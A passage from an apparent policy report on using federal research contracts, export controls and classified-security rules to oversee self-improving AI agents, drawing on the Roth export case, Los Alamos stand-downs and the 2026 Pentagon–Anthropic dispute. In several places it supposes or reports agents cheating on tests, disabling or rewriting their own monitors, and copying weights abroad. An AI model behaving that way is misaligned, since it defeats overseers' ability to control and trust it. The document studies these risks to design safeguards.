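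Roth nevertheless wanted two graduate students to work with him: Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese national. Daniel Sherman, Roth's former student and a principal at the company, objected to Dai's involvement. They settled on a simple version of a technology control plan. Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company, while Dai would work at the university without it. The separation broke down, and Dai eventually got access to the project's weekly reports. Dai also worked with the Force Stand, a device the project had built to test the actuators, and an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, had access to it too.

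When Roth proposed replacing Dai with Nourgostar, Sherman objected again, and Roth asked the university for support. Its export control officer, Robin Witherspoon, concluded that the data was controlled and told Roth so by email and phone. She also warned him not to take anything from Phase II on an upcoming trip to China, and Sherman got him to agree that he wouldn't.

In May 2006, Roth flew to China with a printed weekly report and other project reports on a flash drive. His laptop held a proposal to DARPA with export-control markings on all but one page. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip, but Roth had Dai send him a paper containing Phase II data through a Chinese professor's email account.

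Kidwell writes in *University professor is Arms Control Act violator* that the FBI and Air Force investigators opened a joint inquiry that same month. In September 2008, a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, 15 export violations and one count of wire fraud. The Department of Justice described the fraud as depriving the university of Roth's honest services. Each export violation carried up to ten years in prison. The judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison and two years of supervised release, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

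Roth argued on appeal that the data wasn't controlled yet, because the project was still going to test the actuators on a commercially available aircraft. The Sixth Circuit rejected this in January 2011 because the project's final goal was a military drone and the controls covered every stage of research leading up to it. Roth also argued that the government had to prove he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The court held that the government only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October (Export Law Blog, *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Roth Appeal*, 2011).

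The government punished Roth for violating the controls, but the controls didn't keep the data from Dai. The separation between the students depended on Roth, who thought it was unnecessary. The case also involves only a violation that the government found out about, so an agency can't use it to estimate how many go undetected.

The warnings probably mattered as much as the contract. The judge had told the jury not to convict Roth if he had made a mistake or believed in good faith that his conduct was legal, and Witherspoon's email made it hard for him to claim either. The example award should likewise name an official who rules in writing on whether a particular change is covered research, so that an engineer who ignores a ruling can't plausibly blame a vague definition.

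The court's view of research stages is also useful, although export controls extend from a planned weapon back to the early research behind it. The scope clause in the example award has to cover agents that exist now and successors that nobody has designed, so the project's final goal can't be used to define its scope.

### Model weights and training methods in late 2026

The United States adopted an export control specifically for model weights in January 2025 but never enforced it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), created the control in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule covered certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers don't publish the weights. It left out models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding.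 In May 2025, the bureau announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect, although many people had described it as rescinded.

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew the classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new controls concern chips. For example, exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a data center that they know will supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China. These controls would hardly affect a company that trained its agents on American machines for an American agency.

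As of early December 2026, weights therefore have no classification of their own, but embargoes and restrictions on particular users still apply, and ITAR could cover a model built for a weapon. Training know-how is in a similar position, because the EAR control technology mainly when someone needs it to develop, produce or use a listed item, and a general-purpose AI model isn't one. An engineer probably wouldn't need a license to explain to most foreign colleagues how the agents train their successors.

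On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could access its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Two weeks later, Commerce exempted those employees and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5.

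It isn't clear that Commerce had the power to do this. Its bureau had held for years that letting foreigners use software on an American server wasn't an export if they couldn't download it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Someone who sends a prompt to a model never sees its weights or source code. But people can use a model's answers to train another model to copy its abilities, so Commerce might argue that access gives away the technology. According to Harvard Law Review, that argument is weak for ordinary users, but direct access to the weights probably does count as a release. The deemed-export rule might therefore apply to the engineers in the example award even if it doesn't apply to the company's customers. An Anthropic customer sued over the letter in June.

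Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments. The commitments are much closer to oversight clauses than the original order was, and Commerce got them in 18 days without paying for any research. But the agreement depends on a legal theory that a court may reject.

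### What export rules would miss

Export rules decide who may receive a technology, which is a different question from whether the research is safe:

| Event in the example award | Export rules | Oversight terms |
|---|---|---|
| A Canadian engineer in the company's US office opens the agents' weights for an approved experiment | The company may need a license, if Commerce controls the weights | No breach |
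| The agents disable their own monitor, and only Americans have access to them | No violation | The company must report it and test the agents again |
| The agents copy their weights to a server abroad | Possibly an illegal export, if Commerce controls the weights | A four-hour notice and an automatic halt |
| The company publishes the weights | The EAR generally don't apply to published software | No term forbids it so far |

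The Anthropic letter had the same limitation. Its license requirement applied to foreign persons, so American employees could have kept using Mythos 5 to build its successor. An order like this could also make research less safe. If two of the example award's three reviewers were foreign nationals and lost access overnight, one person would have to read all the agents' changes. The contract should require the company to cut the number of experiments in proportion whenever it loses reviewers.

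Criminal penalties would still be worth having, because the threat of prison may deter a manager whose company could easily afford to lose $48 million. But an agency can't create a crime by writing a contract. Unless Congress makes it illegal to run untested self-improving agents, prosecutors would mostly have to rely on existing laws, such as those against lying to the government about the tests.

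The agency can itself close the gap shown in the last row of the table. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so a stop-work order could not recall the copies. The example award should therefore let the company publish the weights of a covered system only after the agency has accepted that version.

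## How well controls in classified research agreements have held

Classified research agreements go further than export rules. The government approves the company and its managers before they see any secrets, and its inspectors can return without warning. The Department of Energy's nuclear laboratories have additional controls, including fines and fees that depend on safety and security. The department has used nearly all of these at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico.

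### The classified contract

If the agency classified the example award as Secret, it would attach a DD Form 254, the Pentagon's security specification for contracts. The form specifies what clearance the company needs, what kinds of classified information it will handle and whether it may store that information on its own premises. It also cites guidance on what to classify and restricts public release. The company would complete another DD Form 254 for each subcontractor that needed access.

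This form defines scope by information, which would be awkward for agents that write new code and reports all day, because somebody would have to decide whether each document reveals a secret. With 500 experiments a month, the company would probably mark everything Secret, including much that outside reviewers could safely have read.

The company also needs a facility clearance, a government finding that it is eligible for access to classified information. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, part of the industrial security rules in 32 CFR Part 117, sets the conditions. A company can't apply for its own clearance, so a federal agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it. It must be organized under US law, located in the United States and free of excessive foreign influence. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official responsible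 for guarding against insider threats all need personal clearances.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees most of the Pentagon's cleared contractors. Under eCFR's *Procedures*, the overseeing agency reviews each company's security repeatedly, sometimes unannounced, and may examine any area the company controls. The company must inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify in writing that it has corrected any problems. The rules set no minimum number of government reviews, so outside scrutiny depends on the agency's staffing and view of the risk.

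If a company learns that it may have lost classified information, it must start an inquiry immediately. According to eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, it must report a confirmed loss "promptly" and later send a final report that describes the corrective action and names the person mainly responsible. The regulation sets no deadline, though the overseeing agency can, so "promptly" could lead to the same kind of argument that NIH and EcoHealth had about "immediately". Naming people helps the government spot repeat offenders, but it may discourage an employee from admitting a mistake.

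### What a company loses with its clearance

If the overseeing agency invalidates a clearance, the company can't bid on or win new classified contracts, and it can continue existing ones only if the agencies that awarded them agree. If the agency revokes the clearance, the company must return all its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. The agency can revoke a clearance if, for example, the company is unable or unwilling to protect classified information.

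If the company in the example award also had $400 million of classified work for other agencies, a serious security failure on the $48 million award could put all $448 million at risk. The government wouldn't have to prove fraud or wait for an option date. Debarment is the only penalty in the example award that could also put the company's work for other agencies at risk.

The threat of revoking a clearance works best against a traditional defense contractor. An AI company that earns nearly all its money from ordinary customers could lose its clearance and stay in business. Revocation is also so severe that officials may reserve it for disasters, so invalidation is the more useful tool. It is temporary and can allow existing work to continue.

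### Fees, fines and compliance orders at nuclear laboratories

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, reimburses the companies and universities that run its laboratories and also pays them a fee. Part of the fee depends on a yearly rating that covers safety and security.

The department can also fine its contractors and subcontractors for breaking rules on classified information. Under eCFR's *Procedural Rules for the Assessment of Civil Penalties* (2005), known as 10 CFR Part 824, the maximum is $187,668 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A 1999 law originally set the figure at $100,000, as a list of penalties from the Department of Energy (2025) records. A single violation that lasted 182 days could therefore cost up to:

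$$182 \times \$187{,}668 \approx \$34.2\text{ million}$$

That is close to the $36 million ceiling for the six false certificates in the example award, and the department wouldn't have to show that it lost money. However, a year's fines for certain listed operators can't exceed their fees for that year, and the department can't fine individual employees. The operator has 30 days to reply to a preliminary notice and can contest a final penalty at a hearing or in court.

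The Secretary of Energy can also issue a compliance order when a contractor's conduct creates a risk that classified information will leak, even if nobody has broken a rule. The order requires a fix, and ignoring the order can lead to a fine. This is a sensible way to deal with unforeseen gaps in the rules.

The penalty rule may not last. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) proposed that it expire after one year unless the department extended it, while the rules on protecting classified information would get five years. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the department withdrew a fast-track version in July after objections, but an identical proposal under the ordinary process was still pending. eCFR's *Civil penalties* shows the section still in force in August with the same maximum. If the rule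 expired, the 1999 law would still authorize fines, but the department would have no procedure for imposing them.

### The 2004 stand-down at Los Alamos

On July 7, 2004, staff at Los Alamos reported that two classified computer disks were missing. A week later, a laser partially blinded a student who wasn't wearing eye protection. The director consulted the National Nuclear Security Administration and the University of California, which ran the laboratory, and on July 16 he suspended everything except critical work.

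GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes how the laboratory restarted work. Managers and NNSA's on-site office sorted 384 activities by risk. The 341 low-risk ones, such as office work, needed an associate director's approval, and nearly all resumed within about a month. The 25 moderate-risk and 18 high-risk activities needed approval from both the laboratory's director and the head of the on-site office. Some urgent work continued throughout under special oversight. The stand-down officially ended on May 27, 2005, more than ten months after it began.

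The two missing disks had never existed. Somebody had created inventory numbers for them, and employees later falsified records to hide the error. The stand-down was expensive but still useful. The director had also been worried about a rising number of accidents, and the reviews found more than 3,400 safety and security problems, including 430 that staff had to fix before restarting.

Nobody knows what it cost. The laboratory estimated $121 million, and NNSA put the upper limit at $370 million. GAO uses an imaginary unit with daily labor costs of $10,000 to explain much of the difference. Low-risk work makes up 40% of the unit's time, moderate-risk work 50% and high-risk work 10%:

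| What has restarted | Daily cost by the laboratory's method | Daily cost by NNSA's method |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Low-risk work | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Low-risk and moderate-risk work | $1,000 | $10,000 |

NNSA knew that its method overstated the cost, but the agency couldn't verify how people had divided their time. The laboratory had no accounting code for the stand-down until January 2005. Reconstructing just the time charges since October would have taken 16,104 staff hours and cost about $1.6 million. The laboratory's method left out most support costs. Including them would have raised its estimate to about $155 million.

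Almost all the delayed programs had recovered by the end of September 2005, according to their managers. Some recovered by leaving scientists less time to analyze test results. Other organizations also suffered. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, couldn't build 300 planned components because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a part, and some international nuclear inspectors went to work without their usual training course.

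The government paid for nearly all of this, and GAO thought that was reasonable because the contract allowed safety stand-downs and NNSA had taken part in the key decisions. NNSA questioned $14.3 million of the costs, and the dispute was still unresolved when GAO reported.

In January 2005, NNSA announced what it called the largest fee cut in the history of the national laboratories (NNSA 2005). The university lost $2.1 million for an unsatisfactory rating in operations, and NNSA's administrator cut just over $3 million more because of the seriousness of the problems. The university received $2.9 million out of a possible $8.7 million, less than even the $3.5 million that was supposed to be fixed. But the combined cut of about $5.1 million was only 0.3% of the laboratory's yearly operating costs. Even on the laboratory's low estimate, the stand-down cost the government about $24 for every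 dollar it cut from the university's fee.

### The 2006 breach and who paid

In October 2006, police on a drug raid found computer storage devices and more than 1,000 pages of classified documents in a trailer belonging to a former employee of a Los Alamos subcontractor. According to Campus Safety's *Nuclear Laboratory Fined $3 Million for Lab Breach* (2007), she said she had taken them home to catch up on scanning work, and she pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor.

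In 2003, the Department of Energy decided to open the contract to run Los Alamos National Laboratory to competition. The University of California was the sole operator until June 2006, when a consortium called Los Alamos National Security took over. The university was a member of the consortium, according to GAO.

Government Technology reports that in July 2007 NNSA proposed a $3 million penalty for the university, the largest the Department of Energy had ever assessed. NNSA also proposed a $300,000 penalty for the consortium. The department's *Compliance Order* (2007) required the consortium to correct its security problems and set fines of up to $100,000 per violation per day if it didn't.

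The university objected that it hadn't been in charge at the time and that the culprit wasn't its employee. NNSA rejected both arguments. NNSA (2007) blamed deficiencies in security controls that the university had set up. In the final notice, quoted in The UCSD Guardian, NNSA wrote that the university "may not escape liability" just because a subcontractor's worker had exploited those weaknesses shortly after the university left. The university had failed to use measures such as physical checks or escorts to stop people from taking material out of the secure room.

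In December 2007, NNSA accepted the university's offer to pay $2.8 million, take responsibility and drop its request for court review (NNSA 2007). The case took 14 months from the discovery, much less time than the False Claims Act settlements over cybersecurity.

| Date | Operator | Reason | Amount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | University of California | Safety and security failures in fiscal 2004 | About $5.1 million | Lost from its fee |
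| February 2007 | University of California | Poor operational performance | $1.1 million | Waived by law |
| 2007 | University of California | The 2006 breach | $3 million | Settled for $2.8 million |
| July 2007 | Los Alamos National Security | The 2006 breach | $300,000 | Proposed, alongside the compliance order |
| July 2015 | Los Alamos National Security | Poor control of a classified shipment | $192,500 | Final notice of violation |

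The waived penalty appears in the Department of Energy's *Enforcement Letter, Los Alamos National Security, LLC* (2007). The 2015 fine concerned an item that the laboratory had recorded as shipped to Nevada in 2007. Staff noticed in December 2012 that the contents didn't match the paperwork, according to Exchange Monitor. NNSA (2015) considered the consortium's corrective actions and issued the final notice about eight years after the shipment.

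Los Alamos had an on-site federal office, conditional fees, fines and a contract that allowed stand-downs, and still had serious failures. The 2006 breach, which police discovered by accident, came only 17 months after the stand-down ended. GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008) calls it the latest in a series of incidents over almost a decade. Before the stand-down, the head of the on-site office had discussed smaller halts with the laboratory's managers, but they hadn't agreed on a plan.

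The controls did have some effect. The laboratory cut its stock of classified disks, drives and similar items from more than 80,000 in late 2003 to about 20,000 by March 2005, and put the remaining items in 20 central vaults. It's also hard to generalize from Los Alamos, because the head of the on-site office considered its safety culture much less rigorous than that of other department sites. Officials there blamed a long-standing belief that the precautions were too cumbersome and not really necessary. Engineers who want to run the next experiment might see a cheating test the same way.

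### What secrecy costs oversight

The public could learn a lot about Los Alamos because GAO could describe missing disks, delays and costs without revealing how a weapon works. A report on AI agents would be harder to write because the most useful detail might be how an agent got past its monitor, which an agency would have good reason to classify. Other companies might then run agents with the same flaw, and outside scientists couldn't check whether the proposed fix worked.

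An employee who thought the agency was ignoring a problem would also have fewer people to tell. The security rules provide government hotlines, but someone who took classified evidence to a journalist or an uncleared researcher could go to prison.

Requiring clearances would also narrow the choice of evaluators. Some of the few organizations that can test frontier agents may have foreign staff or no cleared managers. Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't get a US facility clearance, so it would need an arrangement between the two governments. A limited clearance for a single contract could help an American nonprofit, but the agency would have to show a compelling need and accept the risk in writing. The agency should start the process before the award begins, because an evaluator cleared in month 9 would miss the month 6 gate.

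Even perfect security wouldn't show that the agents are safe. A DCSA reviewer might confirm that the company locks its rooms, clears its staff and protects its network, while the agents inside that network cheat on their tests and rewrite their own monitor. Security reviews don't include anything like the 1,000-run cheating test.

Classified networks have one safety benefit, which is their separation from the internet. OpenAI's agents could hardly have reached Hugging Face from a properly isolated network. But the 2006 breach showed that people can carry material out of an isolated room. The agents' successors would also be taken off the network, with official approval, if the company later used them in a commercial product.

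### What an unclassified award could borrow

The agency can get several of these controls without classifying anything. The most useful is probably advance approval of the places where the agents run:

> The company may run covered systems only at computing sites the agency has approved. Before approval, the company must show that the agents cannot reach outside networks without permission or edit their logs, and that a named manager can stop every job. The agency may inspect a site without notice. If a site no longer meets these conditions, the contracting officer may suspend its approval. No new version may start there during a suspension, but accepted versions may continue if the contracting officer agrees in writing.

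The last sentence is modeled on an invalidated clearance and gives the agency a milder option than a complete halt. For research the company funds alone, the requirement should cover only systems whose results may be used in work under the award. Otherwise, the company would have to seek approval for much of its commercial business.

A site approval under one contract would apply less widely than a facility clearance. Agencies could extend its effect by recognizing each other's approvals, as the security agencies do. A company that lost one approval would then have trouble on all its federal AI awards. This would require a shared policy, since one contracting officer can't bind another agency.

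Resident inspectors would be fairly cheap. The audit budget already pays for one full-time person, at 160 hours a month, who could work at the company. A second inspector would cost another $576,000 over 24 months and raise the audit budget to about $2.4 million, or 5.1% of the award. The second inspector should cover weekends, when several of OpenAI's alerts came. Both should rotate after a year, because inspectors who share an office with the engineers may become reluctant to challenge them. They also need to be able to contact the contracting officer directly. At Los Alamos, the head of the on-site office was the senior contracting officer, so he could approve a restart himself.

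Fees at risk need to be large enough to matter. For the Los Alamos contract that began in 2006, NNSA planned a maximum annual fee of $53.4 million to $79.7 million, with 70% of it depending on performance. That put at least $37 million a year at risk, compared with $5.2 million under the university's contract. In the example award, 70% of the $3 million fee would be $2.1 million. Acceptance of the final agents already determines $1.5 million of that, and the other $600,000 could depend on complete records and on-time incident reports.

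The operator could also earn up to 13 extra years on the new Los Alamos contract. GAO objected that a performance score of 85% would be enough to qualify, while Sandia's operator needed 90%. NNSA replied that the score was only the first step and that its administrator would apply further criteria. An agency that uses future work as a reward should write down any such criteria before the work starts.

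A few smaller terms are also worth copying. The company should create an accounting code for stoppages on the first day, so that nobody has to guess what a halt cost. The company should have to tell the agency about problems at its subcontractors, and they should have to report problems at the company, because a firm that retrains the agents may notice something the company would prefer not to report. The contracting officer should also be able to order a fix for a dangerous gap even if it breaks no term of the contract. The government should pay for the fix unless the company was negligent.

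The agency can't copy the fines. Part 824 applies only to the Department of Energy's contractors and only to classified information, and a court would probably refuse to enforce a similar daily penalty in an ordinary contract. The government would need a new law to fine a company $187,668 for each day it ran untested agents.

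## Keeping the clauses in force when the government depends on the contractor

Oversight terms work only if an official is willing to use them. Suppose that by month 12 of the example award, the agency has begun using the agents to find flaws in its own networks. The newest version then fails the cheating test, with 15 cheats in 1,000 runs when the limit is 12. The contracting officer can decline to order the next six months of work, but the agency's security staff would then lose a tool they rely on, so it would be much easier for the officer to decide that 15 is close enough.

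An agency could also misuse its powers, for example by halting a company's research to punish it for criticizing the agency. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic involved both dependence on a contractor and an alleged abuse of power against it.

### From "any lawful use" to the courts

Anthropic held one of the Pentagon's $200 million prototype agreements from July 2025. Its model Claude also ran on classified networks through the Maven Smart System, a military platform from the data company Palantir. Anthropic said its Pentagon contracts had never included use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

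In January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that this meant removing any restriction a vendor had added beyond what the law requires. Anthropic refused to give up its two restrictions. On February 27, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. The military reportedly kept using Claude in operations in Iran.

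The Pentagon had used two separate laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results:

- **The California case** concerned the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the president's order. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that she found no credible threat behind the designation, only retaliation for the company's public criticism during contract negotiations. She permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).
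- **The Washington case** concerned the designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713, a law on the security of federal supply chains. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

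On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the second case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The second designation therefore apparently still stood in early December, while Judge Lin's order blocked the first.

### Limits on use and limits on research

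Anthropic wanted to limit what the government did with a finished model, whereas the terms in the example award limit what a company does as it builds one. "Any lawful use" language doesn't obviously conflict with the award's terms, because a duty to test each version or keep logs doesn't stop the Pentagon from using a model.

The two kinds of limit overlap when the agency wants to use the agents itself. If a version has failed its cheating test, the company can't run it for covered research, but nothing in the draft terms stops the agency from running its own copy. The contract should forbid the agency from doing so except for testing. A Pentagon lawyer might object that this is the kind of restriction Hegseth wanted removed. The agency could reply that it wrote the restriction itself and can lift it by accepting the version.

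An agency could also use its power to accept versions in ways that weaken safety. Hegseth's memo calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this phrase as potentially covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms. An official could refuse to accept a version because it declines certain military tasks, even though it passed every test. The agency should therefore have to judge each version only by the standards in the contract.

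### Where Tillipman's criticism applies

Tillipman argues that contracts are a poor substitute for public law. She is writing about military use of AI, and her argument applies only partly to research awards.

As she points out, contracts bind only the people who sign them, so a competitor could do the same research without any of the example award's clauses.

Tillipman also argues that remedies come too late. In an ordinary procurement contract, a company that thinks the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and seek money afterward. The company could terminate the contract if the terms allow it, but by then the government has already done what the company objected to. In national security work, the company may not even be able to terminate. She cites a Washington Post report that commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would use "government powers"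 to keep it until it had a replacement.

In research contracts, by contrast, the government enforces the limits. It can order a halt the same day or decline to exercise a contract option, without going to court. The imbalance that hurt Anthropic would help an agency that wanted to stop dangerous research. But it doesn't help if the agency doesn't want to stop the research, because competitors and members of the public generally can't sue to enforce a government contract they aren't party to.

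The most serious problem for a research award may be how easily the parties can change its terms. OpenAI negotiated a Pentagon deal in a few days and announced it hours after Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic. By March 2, after a public backlash, its chief executive had posted amendments on social media. These added a restriction, but two parties can remove one just as quickly. The agency and the company in the example award could use a one-page amendment to delete the test for cheating in teams. The government is supposed to get something in return for giving up a contractual right, but that might be as little as an earlier progress report.

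The OpenAI amendment bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman points out that this word could exempt surveillance that results from some broader task. It would be a bigger problem in a research contract, where the main worry is that agents will disable a monitor without anyone at the company intending it. The incident clause in the example award avoids this problem by covering events regardless of intent.

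Finally, Tillipman thinks technical controls may prevent violations that contract terms can only punish. OpenAI says it runs its models for the Pentagon in the cloud and keeps control of the safety software. For research, the equivalent is an automatic halt when an agent gains unauthorized permissions. The company and the agency can still disable the halt together, but only deliberately.

### The case for speed

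The Pentagon wants fewer restrictions because careful testing might cost lives if a rival military can make decisions faster with AI. Hegseth argues in his memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has also argued that one private company shouldn't set the military's rules (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*).

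Michael's argument is about companies restricting the government, so it isn't a reason against the government restricting a company. The argument about speed does apply to research, but the delays can be short. If the example award had one 72-hour halt every three months, the halts would total 24 days in two years, or about 3% of the time. Most would affect only one version, and the company could often continue with an earlier one. A 90-day stop is a serious delay, but officials would order one only after something had gone badly wrong.

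The memo's comparison also fits a finished tool better than self-improving research. A commander can weigh one model's flaws against the danger of waiting. In self-improving research, a flaw in the current agents could pass into versions the agency hasn't seen yet, and moving faster gives reviewers less time to catch it.

### Why companies will resist more government power

The Anthropic dispute has given contractors a stronger case against letting an agency halt their work, approve their computing sites and read their logs. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's argument that the appeals ruling gives Secretary Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. Anthropic also argues that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

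Judge Lin's ruling would give such a company limited protection. As Popular AI describes it, the government may reject a vendor's terms but may not punish the vendor with powers from outside the disputed contract. A stop-work order is a power under the contract itself. If an agency used one to pressure a company over something else, the company would have to prove that the stated reason was false, which might take months.

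Companies also can't count on one another to resist the government's demands. Tillipman quotes Sam Altman telling OpenAI's staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." That competition makes it harder for a company to restrict military use. It could also help an agency get oversight terms, if the agency asks for them before choosing a contractor and several companies can do the work.

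### Dependence and a shortage of staff

The Pentagon has struggled to replace Claude. In May, it announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Toh and Mullins report that in October it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate substitute, though it was using OpenAI's models more widely.

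Toh and Mullins trace the problem to the military renting most of its AI, which limits its ability to oversee the models and the data behind them. For example, taxpayers paid to develop the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it back to the military.

The agency can reduce this dependence in a research award by asking for the agents, their code and the right to use both. It should also check that it could manage without the company. Before the month 12 gate, two people from a national laboratory could spend four weeks trying to run the last accepted version using only the delivered files and no help from the company. At $150 an hour, their time would cost $48,000, or 0.1% of the award. If they failed, the agency would learn that its threat to end the contract was weaker than it had seemed. This test won't help much if the agents run on another developer's commercial model,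 because that developer could refuse to serve the laboratory.

Staffing is harder to fix with a contract term. The Pentagon's acquisition workforce is shrinking through retirements, buyouts and layoffs. The January memo treats testing and contracting procedures as "blockers" and creates a Barrier Removal Board that can waive them. The remaining staff will therefore have to decide more often which checks to keep.

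If six contracting officers manage 30 awards like this one, and each award needs 30 hours a month, each officer has 150 hours of work a month. If two leave, the other four have seven or eight awards each and, in a 160-hour month, only about 21 hours for each award. The agency can pay outside auditors to read transcripts, but an auditor can't accept a version or order a halt. If nobody should be on call more than one week in four, the agency also needs four on-call technical officers, even for a single award. Several agencies could share them, perhaps through the government's AI center.

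With so few people, it matters a lot what happens when an official does nothing:

| Decision | Result if nobody makes it |
|---|---|
| Accepting a new version | The company continues with the last accepted version |
| Ordering the next six months of work | The funding ends |
| Approving a restart | After ten working days, the company may use the last accepted version if it wasn't involved in the event |
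| Responding to an incident analysis | Nothing changes |
| Deducting money for a missing test | The government pays in full, which weakens any later fraud case |
| Acting on an audit finding | Nothing changes |

The first three results are fairly safe, although an agency that depends on the agents will be tempted to order more work without reading the evidence. The last three results are less secure. The contract could require the cost of a missing test to be deducted from the next invoice unless the contracting officer waives the deduction in writing. It could also bar the agency from accepting a new version while a serious audit finding or incident analysis is unanswered. The company would then have a reason to press the agency for a reply, and it could keep working with the last accepted version while it waited.

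### Safeguards against non-enforcement and misuse

The example award could add the following terms:

> (a) The agency's safety official, who does not report to the program office, may halt any covered system for up to 72 hours. The contracting officer must then decide whether to issue a stop-work order and explain the decision to the safety official in writing. (b) A waiver of a required test, record or incident report must be in writing, covers one version and expires after 30 days. Only an official above the contracting officer may renew it. (c) A waiver, or an amendment that weakens an oversight term, takes effect only after the agency has sent it, with reasons, to its inspector general. The agency must publish it within ten working days, leaving out test tasks and trade secrets. (d) The company must send the inspector general a copy of every four-hour notice. (e) The agency may use its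 halt, audit and approval rights only to carry out the oversight terms. If a halt lasts longer than 72 hours, the agency must give its reasons and consider any reply the company sends within five working days.

**Giving a safety official outside the program office the right to stop work** helps because the program's managers are judged on results. The agency would have to appoint the safety official as a contracting officer with authority limited to halts, since an ordinary official can't order a contractor to stop. An official who isn't affected by delays might halt the work too readily, but even one unnecessary 72-hour halt a month would cost only about $1.7 million over the whole award, or 3.5% of it, if 35% of the company's costs continued during each halt.

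This safeguard would do little if the pressure came from the top. Hegseth and Trump made the main decisions about Anthropic themselves, and a safety official at the Pentagon would work for Hegseth.

Notifying the inspector general gets the information at least partly outside that chain of command. An inspector general can investigate and tell Congress, but can't stop the research, and a president can remove one who causes trouble. Investigations are also slow. The audit of EcoHealth's grants came out more than three years after the missing report was due. For the most serious waivers, such as one that lets a version run after it has failed the cheating test, the agency should notify the relevant committees of Congress at the same time as the inspector general. The rules for prototype agreements already require an official who waives the Comptroller General's audit rights to notify Congress.

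Publishing contract terms takes little effort, and it had some effect in OpenAI's case: the company amended its Pentagon deal after users and employees objected to the terms it had disclosed. However, it didn't publish the whole agreement or identify the type of contract, so outsiders couldn't tell how enforceable the terms were. Public pressure also works better for surveillance than for subjects that interest fewer people, such as how long a company keeps its logs. The main readers of a published waiver would probably be journalists, congressional staff and competitors who had accepted stricter terms.

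Expiring waivers are probably the most useful of these safeguards. An official who wanted to drop the weekly cheating test for all 24 months would need about 24 signatures instead of one, nearly all of them from a superior. A determined agency could still waive the test, but it would be hard to do so by neglect.

Paragraph (e) protects the company by requiring the agency to put its safety reason in writing and to give the company a chance to respond, which Anthropic says it never had. An agency could still invent a reason, but a judge could later compare what it wrote with the evidence.

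All five paragraphs share the weakness that Tillipman identified, because the agency and the company can amend them too. Paragraph (c) would require the agency and the company to report any change, but only a law could remove their power to make it.

### The bills before Congress

The October Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand is the closest to a contract clause. According to Vincent, it would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report who has access to their model weights, any past evasions of safeguards and any "unprompted autonomous actions". They would also have to report security incidents within 72 hours and other serious problems within seven days, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the rules.

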